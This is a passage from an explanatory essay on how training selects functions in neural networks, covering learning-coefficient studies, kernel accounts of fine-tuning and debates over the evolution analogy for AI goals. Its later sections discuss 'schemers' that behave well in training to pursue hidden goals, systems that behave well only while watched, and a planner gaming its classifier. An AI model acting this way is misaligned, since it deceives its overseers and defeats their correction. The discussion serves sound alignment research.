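Suppose x is a single number, the two training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.8/1.125 = 0.71. The specialised predictor estimates almost exactly 1, because a slope of −1 would require noise of five standard deviations. The specialised predictor is closer if the true slope is 1. But if the sequence comes from a new task with slope 0.8, further pairs bring the ridge estimate close to 0.8, while the specialised predictor's estimate stays at 1.

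For any finite M, the specialised predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks. As M grows, the tasks fill the space more densely and the two predictors converge, so ridge regression becomes nearly optimal.

### The general solution appears and fades

The main transformer had two layers and 2.65 million weights. Carroll and colleagues trained it with Adam for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, using the same starting weights for every M. They measured its loss on new tasks throughout training.

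| Training tasks | Behaviour after training | Loss on new tasks during training |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | Specialised | Dips partway towards ridge regression, then rises |
| 16–128 | Specialised | Falls towards ridge regression, then rises |
| 182 and 256 | In between | Falls, then partly rises |
| 362 or more | Close to ridge regression | Falls without a later return to the specialised level |

With still fewer tasks, the transformer learned the specialised solution directly. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128.

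The transformers' predictions on a task common to all the training sets also moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Carroll and colleagues saw this by projecting the predictions onto their main directions of variation. They warn that such projections can show bends even for a random walk, so the rise in the loss on new tasks is stronger evidence.

### A changing trade-off between loss and complexity

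Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence with the free-energy formula. At an intermediate number of tasks M, they expect the specialised solution to have a lower loss than ridge regression but a higher local learning coefficient (LLC, λ). A Bayesian posterior would favour ridge regression at first and the specialised solution once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. With few tasks, the specialised solution has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the posterior never favours ridge regression. With many tasks, the loss difference is so small that the posterior switches very late.

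Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by sampling around the final weights. Among transformers that ended specialised, the estimate rose with the number of tasks, and it exceeded the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge stage began to appear. This supports the account, because the loss curves did not guarantee it. However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, although storing 128 tasks should take more precision than storing 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers may approximate the specialised predictor incompletely.

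The timing is a harder test. With 128 tasks, a few pairs are usually enough to identify the task. Ridge regression has to estimate eight numbers, so its expected squared error after j pairs is still roughly 8 − j, or about 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 after three to seven pairs. These errors add up to 15, so the loss difference averaged over 16 predictions is about 1. If the difference in λ were 1,000, the posterior would switch near n = 9,100, or after about nine training steps. But the loss on new tasks didn't start rising until step 14,700, after 15 million sequences. For the posterior to switch that late, the difference in λ would have to be about 910,000, around two-thirds of the largest λ possible with 2.65 million weights.

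So the number of sequences seen in training can't simply replace n in the formula. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance and say the principle that governs training is still unknown. A simpler explanation is that gradient descent finds the ridge solution sooner because that solution doesn't require learning the individual tasks. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics has the same general pattern.

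The account also predicts that the specialised solution should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite M, yet transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression. The transformer may lack the capacity to store so many tasks accurately, and smaller transformers did have slightly lower thresholds. Training may also have been too short, or the weights may have become harder to change. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion, and they couldn't measure λ for the specialised solution in these cases because training never reached it.

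### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to look for stages in training without specifying in advance what the network would learn. Their language model had two layers of attention heads and about three million weights, and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the Pile. They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

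| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began using token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads came to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer induction heads formed, and predictions improved late in the context |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

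An induction head helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mira Okafor" appears early in a text and "Mira" appears again, the head attends to what followed the first "Mira" and raises the probability of "Okafor". The induction head relies on the previous-token heads in the first layer, which record the token before each position.

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different starting weights and data orders. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights, using a new task for each sequence. It first learned to predict zero, then to use the earlier pairs. In two later stages, the estimated λ fell while the transformer became worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, went to zero during those stages, so changes in other weights had less effect on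 the output. Two Hessian-based measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries in this model.

These results show that λ can reveal changes that are hard to see in the loss, even before anyone knows what to look for. They don't show that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. Learning an induction circuit changes both the network's predictions and the set of weight changes that preserve them, so measurements of behaviour and λ should change together whichever theory of selection is correct. Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal connection to future work, despite the word "Drives" in their title.

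The match between stages and behaviour also depends on choices made by Hoogland and colleagues. The stage boundaries vary with the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how flat the curve must be to count as level. They chose the behavioural measures separately for each model and don't claim to have found every important change. Some changes also crossed the boundaries. For example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began interacting in the second stage. Most checkpoints also aren't at a minimum of the loss, although a strong pull towards the checkpoint kept the estimates stable.

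The estimated λ fell in the third stage of the language model's training, which is a problem for the loss-complexity account. When a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the two main terms of the free energy favour it at every sample size, so they do not explain why the network would reach the more complex solution first. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of such stages an open problem.

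### Choosing data to steer the solution

Changing the training data is a stronger test than observing a correlation. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to predict which changes to the data would change the solution that training reaches. They sampled weights around a trained network and measured a susceptibility for each training example. The susceptibility predicts how a chosen property of the posterior will respond if that example counts slightly more in training. It equals the negative covariance, over the sampled weights, between that property and the example's loss relative to the average.

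Let the matrix χ hold the susceptibilities, with one row per property and one column per example. A small change dh in the example weights changes the properties by

dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change dμ, Wang and Murfet use the smallest dh that achieves it, which they compute with the pseudoinverse of χ.

They first applied this to the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, using the loss contributions of its 16 attention heads as the properties. One pattern in the susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet then trained new models with the loss on the most strongly linked tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Unmodified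 training usually produced one induction head, while a multiplier of 4 often produced three.

This confirms that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens. It's a weak test of singular learning theory, though, because almost any theory predicts that a network will not learn to continue repeated sequences unless training rewards it.

The second experiment tested the claim that the posterior favours solutions with lower λ when their losses are equal. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. As a result, a rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only compares the two counts both fitted the data perfectly. The omitted strings can be used to test which rule a network has learned, because only the counting rule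 accepts them.

Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule much more than for the other, and found two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))((((", have two too many parentheses of one kind, and when they are read from left to right, closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for more of the string than the reverse. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no direct evidence for either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset.

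| Training data | Intended change in λ | Measured change in λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, nearly unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned the counting rule. With the almost-equal strings, more networks learned the nesting rule than before, as Wang and Murfet had intended, but λ didn't change as they had planned. They suggest the change to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. In both cases, the rule whose relative λ fell became more common.

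This is better evidence than the stage boundaries that λ is linked to the outcome of training, because the intervention came first. But it doesn't show that training samples from the posterior. Under the free-energy formula, ignoring the smaller terms, a difference of 1 in λ with 100,000 examples gives odds of 100,000 to 1. Unless the smaller terms nearly cancelled that difference, a posterior would put almost all its weight on one rule, whereas training on the original data gave a mixture of both. The mixture fits more easily with Scherlis and Belrose's weaker hypothesis that volume affects how often training ends in each basin.

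The added strings may also have changed what was easiest to learn. A network can reject "(())))" by counting, so more such strings strengthen the gradient towards counting. In "))((((" the first parenthesis shows that the string is wrong, so strings like this favour checking order. This explanation predicts the same shifts without using λ. Distinguishing the two explanations would require examples that change λ in one direction and the speed of learning in the other.

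### Fine-tuning with a fixed kernel

Large language models are usually pretrained on a great deal of text, which produces general features, and then fine-tuned for a particular task, sometimes with only a few dozen labelled examples. Kernel theory seems a poor guide to pretraining, where the features have to form, but it may describe fine-tuning better if fine-tuning needs only small changes to the network.

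*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which the neural tangent kernel at the pretrained weights describes fine-tuning. The change in output at each training step must be approximately linear in the change in weights, and the output gradients must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. If both conditions hold, the network can overfit only in limited ways, because fine-tuning a single output on 24 examples adds just a weighted sum of 24 kernel functions to the pretrained function, even if the network has 100 million weights.

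The result depends on how the task is posed. One can add a new output layer to the pretrained network, or add a prompt to the input and have the network fill in a blank. To label a film review, for example, the network might choose between "great" and "terrible" to complete "This is". A network pretrained to fill in blanks may nearly solve the prompted task before fine-tuning starts. Malladi and colleagues assume that a suitably prompted network solves the task perfectly in the limit of infinite width, and prove that fine-tuning can then follow a fixed kernel. A network with a random new output layer doesn't satisfy that assumption.

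In the one-weight model s(w² − 1) with s = 1, moving the output from 0 to 1 doubles the kernel, but moving it from 0 to 0.1 increases the kernel by only 10%. Pretraining can therefore make later training lazy by leaving less error to correct.

Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for Adam. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam behaves like sign descent, so a step on x′ changes the output at x in proportion to

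K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

In the two-weight linear model, a step on (1, 2) changes the output by 3η at (1, 2) and by η at (1, 0). Fitting the answer 5 at (1, 2) from zero weights therefore gives 5/3 at (1, 0), as in the earlier calculation for Adam. This kernel isn't symmetric, because a step on (1, 2) changes the output at (1, 3) by 4η, while a step on (1, 3) changes the output at (1, 2) by 3η. Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also used a version that takes the signs of both gradients.

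The formula applies only early in training, before Adam's dependence on past gradients matters. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2023 result that no kernel describes Adam's training in general when batches are large. Fine-tuning is often short enough for this approximation to be reasonable, and in their tests, sign-based updates performed about as well as Adam.

Across 14 language tasks, the fixed kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. When the kernel performed well, kernel dynamics often described the course of fine-tuning too. The prompt's importance supports the theory of Malladi and colleagues, because the prompt changes how closely the task resembles pretraining. They also cite an earlier image-recognition study in which the pretrained kernel came within six percentage points of fine-tuning. But on some of the language tasks fine-tuning changes the features, and a good kernel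 score alone doesn't prove that the network followed the kernel.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues also use the kernel to explain why fine-tuning can work when it is restricted to a small subspace of the weights. In LoRA, a widely used method, the original matrix W stays fixed and training changes only a low-rank correction BA. B starts at zero, and A starts with random entries. Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to W. At the start, the gradient with respect to A is zero and the gradient with respect to B is G(x)Aᵀ, so the kernel is

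⟨G(x)Aᵀ, G(x′)Aᵀ⟩

If A has r rows and its entries have variance 1/r, the average of this kernel over random A is ⟨G(x), G(x′)⟩, the kernel for training W itself. For a rank-one gradient and r = 8, a diagonal kernel value typically deviates from this average by 50%. If 48 such matrices contribute equally and independently, the deviation of their sum is about 7%. A small rank can therefore preserve most of the kernel, in which case gradient descent in the lazy regime selects a similar function.

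This argument for gradient descent fails if the correction has to be large. If a single weight has correction ba, where b starts at 0 and a at 1, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² equal to 1. By the time ba reaches c, the kernel a² + b² has therefore grown from 1 to √(1 + 4c²), an increase of 2% for c = 0.1 but of more than 100% for c = 1. Training the weight directly would keep the kernel constant, so LoRA can leave the lazy regime even when full fine-tuning wouldn't, for the same reason the factorised linear models do.

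### The size of the models tested

The largest transformer used to test the changing trade-off in regression had 2.65 million weights. The language model used for both the training stages and the induction intervention had about three million. To study the choice between equal-loss algorithms, Wang and Murfet compared λ across datasets for networks with three layers and four attention heads per layer. They also cite a 2026 analysis of the language model Pythia-14M, but that analysis compared groups of susceptibilities with features found by another method and didn't test which solution training selects.

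Malladi and colleagues use the kernel account to study why fine-tuning a model with 10⁸ or more weights on a few dozen examples doesn't cause overfitting. Such a model is over 30 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, but pretraining has selected most of its features before fine-tuning starts.

The computation required is only part of the reason the tests of λ used small models. The harder problem is the lack of exact values to check the estimates against. Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation needed to estimate λ grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Estimating it throughout one run of their language model took about 200 GPU hours, so the same procedure would take about 6,700 for a model with 100 million weights. For their repeat runs, they used fewer samples and needed only about two hours each on a TPU, a chip designed for neural networks.

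## The comparison of training with natural selection

The theories covered so far use a network, its data and its optimiser to predict which function training selects. Many arguments about the goals of future AI systems rely instead on a comparison with human evolution. Like gradient descent, natural selection adjusts many inner parameters according to their results, so some writers treat its outcome as evidence about what gradient descent will produce.

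### Goals that differ from the selection criterion

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the objective that training selects for from the objective, if any, that the trained system pursues. Humans are the standard example of a gap between the two. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, and it produced people who like sweet food, friendship and sex. These likings helped their ancestors leave descendants, but people now use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody could have predicted a taste for ice cream from selection for reproductive success, and that an AI's preferences will be about as hard to predict from its training.

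The comparison is strongest when it uses humans as a counterexample to the claim that enough selection for an outcome always produces minds that want that outcome. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional debaters, adds that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. Its pessimist accepts that gradient descent differs from selection but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. However, we can't infer from one case how often a gap appears between what a process selects for and what the resulting minds want, or how large that gap usually is.

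The analogy is also about behaviour in new situations, whereas most of the theory is about test error. A system with an unintended goal can have a test error of zero if the goal leads to the right behaviour on data like the training data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss a biological version of this problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots eat the same things wherever the dots are usually flies, so selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only needs to produce the right behaviour in situations the animal is likely to meet. That is a reasonable answer to Fodor, but the worry about AI goals is mainly about situations that training didn't cover.

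### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution combined two very different processes. Selection changed the genome slightly once per generation, while each brain learned from scratch. At two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but everything it learned was lost at death except what culture passed on.

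Pope argues mainly against the claim that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human capabilities did. He attributes the human jump to culture. If culture keeps even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump from the same cause. He thinks AI could still advance quickly for other reasons.

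The two-level structure also matters for goals. A brain learns from rewards and prediction errors, neither of which refers to reproductive fitness. People who like ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same learning system on different data, rather than as one trained system behaving differently on new inputs.

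This is a good objection to the usual form of the analogy, but the reward system evolved in one environment and now operates in another. A defender can also restate the argument without evolution. Suppose a designer gives people a taste for sugar so that they will eat ripe fruit, and later finds them drinking artificially sweetened drinks. The developer's reward signal corresponds to the taste for sugar, and training corresponds to a lifetime. The question is then whether a reward signal keeps tracking what its designer wanted, which researchers can test directly on networks.

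Transformers have something like a two-level structure. The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues inferred a new task within each sequence while their weights stayed fixed. But those sequences contained only 16 pairs, and every training step then corrected the weights for errors made within them. A human genome is not corrected this way during the billion or so updates of a brain's development.

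*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related objection about control. Selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing the organism learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. The paper compares selection to tuning an algorithm that trains a network. The network's quirks would then be hard to predict from the objective used to tune the algorithm. The paper describes human learning as a closer parallel to gradient descent. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

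S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, replies that this fails for extramarital sex, which people have even in societies that condemn it. Both could be right, since the first example is about what people come to believe and S.K.'s is about what they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent differ in this way, but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's small size forced selection to rely on simple devices. In their example, genes that made people real friends were simpler than genes that encoded a full guide to when faking friendship is advantageous.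 Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so they expect it to find other solutions.

This reply contrasts evolution with training. The argument works only if gradient descent favours simple solutions less strongly than selection does, and the extra capacity of networks doesn't establish that. The networks in the random-label experiment had enough capacity to memorise every label, yet they learned general patterns when the labels contained them. The supplement grants that gradient descent has some preference for simplicity, so the dispute is about how strong that preference is and what counts as simple for a network.

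### Control over weights and control over behaviour

Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent adjusts every weight, but this gives less control over behaviour than it seems to. In the two-weight model, gradient descent set both weights, but the output at (1, 0) was still either 1 or 3.4, depending on where training started. Wang and Murfet trained transformers on the same strings of parentheses, and some learned to check the nesting while others only compared the counts.

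One remedy is to add data that separates the candidates. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to the video-game agent that learned to move right instead of going to the coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agent could have learned another rule that fitted the altered episodes, but it learned the intended one.

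This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that training data shapes behaviour fairly predictably. But the experimenters knew which two goals they had to separate and could build levels that separated them. Both may be impossible for a goal that would affect behaviour only once a system could escape human control.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests a comparison that fits this kind of repair better than natural selection does. A breeder, unlike nature, chooses which traits to select for and can change the criterion after an unwanted result, but only if the breeder notices it.

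### Counting functions and counting weights

Another argument for expecting unintended goals is based on counting the possibilities. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies it to "schemers", systems that behave well in training as a means to some other goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. More of the possible systems are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, training should tend to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

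Belrose and Pope argue that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. A function picked at random from these would get an unseen sum right about once in 19,999 attempts, yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

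Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work in which researchers deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks had test accuracy below 53% on a two-class problem, and they lay close in weight space to the path of an ordinary SGD run that reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability is undefined until one specifies how to pick the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks the midpoint at random on a random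 radius, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random inside the circle.

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that a counting argument should count weight settings or programs instead. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long and a general rule takes up 100 of them. The other 900 bits can have any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the rule. If a table of the training examples takes up 600 bits, only 400 remain, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorise the examples with that table. Even if each of those computes a different function, the general rule has at least 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs as all of them together.

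The parameter-function map supports Hubinger's correction. When Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with random weights, the most common function appeared roughly 3 × 10³⁶ times as often as it would if every function were equally likely. Counting weights also doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, because researchers choose the distribution of the starting weights. The overfitting example therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count weights.

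But the correction also removes the simple argument for expecting schemers. The number of possible goals now matters only through how much weight space leads to scheming and how much leads to honest behaviour, and nobody knows how to measure those amounts. Hubinger uses simplified substitutes, such as a prior that favours small circuits or fast computations, and says he has no airtight proof that deception is likely.

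Another commenter argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal is stored in memory is shorter than an instruction to be helpful, and the unspecified bits then supply an arbitrary goal. This works if the network has a separate place that holds its goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its task. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour.

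The local learning coefficient (λ) could make the comparison more exact, because it determines which of two solutions with the same training loss the posterior eventually favours. A scheming network might need extra precision to decide when to behave well, which would raise its λ, but a network with a specific benign goal might need extra precision too. None of the studies covered here estimates λ for such a pair, and SGD doesn't reliably follow the posterior anyway.

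Even a correct count of weight settings would describe only the starting point of training. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* imagines listing every weight setting of an enormous transformer and expects very few of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The post's author replies that, by the same reasoning, very few organisms as intelligent as a mouse should have legs, because most of the DNA sequences that could build such a brain wouldn't build legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. These replies show that selection can make an outcome likely even if it is a tiny share of the possibilities, but they don't show that training selects for friendly goals.

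Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Kernel theory predicts this bias, but the order in which a network learns functions depends on the kernel and the data. Once a network has learned features, a cue that is subtle in the raw text may be prominent in its internal representation. The bias is therefore weak support for such a low probability.

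### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

Some connections between evolution and training are mathematical. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues (2021) proved that training a network by making small random mutations to its weights is equivalent to gradient descent with Gaussian noise.

One version of the procedure adds an independent Gaussian number with variance σ² to every weight. If the loss falls or stays the same, the mutant replaces the original. If the loss rises by ΔL, the mutant replaces it with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β makes selection stricter. For a small mutation δ, the change in loss is about ∇L · δ. Mutations that point against the gradient always survive, and those that point along it survive slightly less often. Averaged over all mutations, the weights therefore change by

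−½βσ² ∇L(w)

at each attempt, which is a step of gradient descent. The random part of the change has a variance of about σ² for each weight. If each attempt counts as σ²/2 units of time, this is the Langevin equation from the discussion of gradient noise, with the same β.

The long-run distribution is therefore also the same, a posterior with a flat prior. Mutation noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in SGD, so the posterior describes this simple form of evolution better than it describes SGD.

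The equivalence holds for the average path, but a single run can end elsewhere. In the two-weight model, runs that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 2) on average, as gradient descent does. But mutations along the line of perfect fits don't affect the loss, so the weights can wander along it, which biologists call neutral drift. With σ = 0.01, the weights typically move a distance of 1 along the line in 10,000 accepted mutations, which changes the output for the input (1, 0) by about 0.9.

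Mutation is also much slower than gradient descent. Most of a random mutation is at right angles to the gradient, so on a loss with equal curvature in all d directions, mutation needs on the order of d attempts to make as much progress as one good gradient step. Buckman writes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, calculates this change far more efficiently than selection does.

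Real populations fit this picture less well. A standard equation in quantitative genetics multiplies the fitness gradient by a matrix of heritable variation, so traits with more heritable variation respond more to selection. If the first weight in the two-weight model had four times the heritable variance of the second, and this ratio stayed constant, the population average would move from (0, 0) to (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). Genomes are also discrete, sexual reproduction recombines them, and organisms change the environment in which they are selected.

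None of this answers Pope's objection. In the theorem of Whitelam and colleagues, mutation acts directly on the weights that determine behaviour, whereas in humans it acts on genes that build a brain, which then learns. The theorem leaves out that learning, which Pope considers the source of human goals.

### Simple outcomes in biology

The parameter-function map also has a counterpart in biology, the genotype-phenotype map, which takes a genetic sequence to the structure or trait it produces. Many sequences can produce the same structure or trait. Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues (2018) proposed the simplicity bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues later applied to neural networks.

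Iain Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) found the expected preference for simple outcomes in protein complexes, folded RNA and a model of gene regulation. Symmetrical structures were especially common. For example, six copies of one protein can form a ring if the protein has a single pair of matching surfaces. If specifying that pair takes 10 bits, a random sequence has about a one in a thousand chance of encoding it. A ring that needs six different pairs would take 60 bits, so the chance falls to about one in 10¹⁸. Mutation therefore produces far more symmetrical rings than irregular ones for selection to act on, even if symmetry has no advantage.

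Dingle's bound applies to proteins and to networks for the same reason. But Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in networks directly, so their result doesn't depend on an analogy with proteins or RNA. An argument from analogy needs evidence that two cases are alike in whatever produced the outcome.

Simplicity also depends on the map from genes to traits or from weights to a network's behavior. A trait that takes few genes to specify may require many constraints on a network's weights. We therefore can't infer from the shared bias toward simplicity whether real friendliness, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a simple solution for genes, is also a simple solution for gradient descent.

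### Which explanations need evolution

Each explanation of low test error in the earlier sections depends on a match between the learner's inductive bias and the data, and none requires an assumption about evolution. The evidence for that match has to come from images, text and networks.

The theories can also make predictions about unfamiliar inputs, as they did for (1, 0) in the two-weight model. But nobody can yet write down the competing solutions in a large network and compute which one training will select, so we can't yet use the theories to predict whether such a network will represent a goal, which of the goals that fit its training it will pursue, or whether it will behave well only while people are watching. The human example shows that a selected system can have goals other than the selection criterion, but we can't use it to predict these things about a network either.

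Finding an explicit objective inside a system wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They think it is much less likely to pick blackmail or hacking, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical plans would lead it to give such schemes the best scores. Predicting this planner's behaviour also requires knowing which plans the model proposes and how the classifier scores unusual ones.
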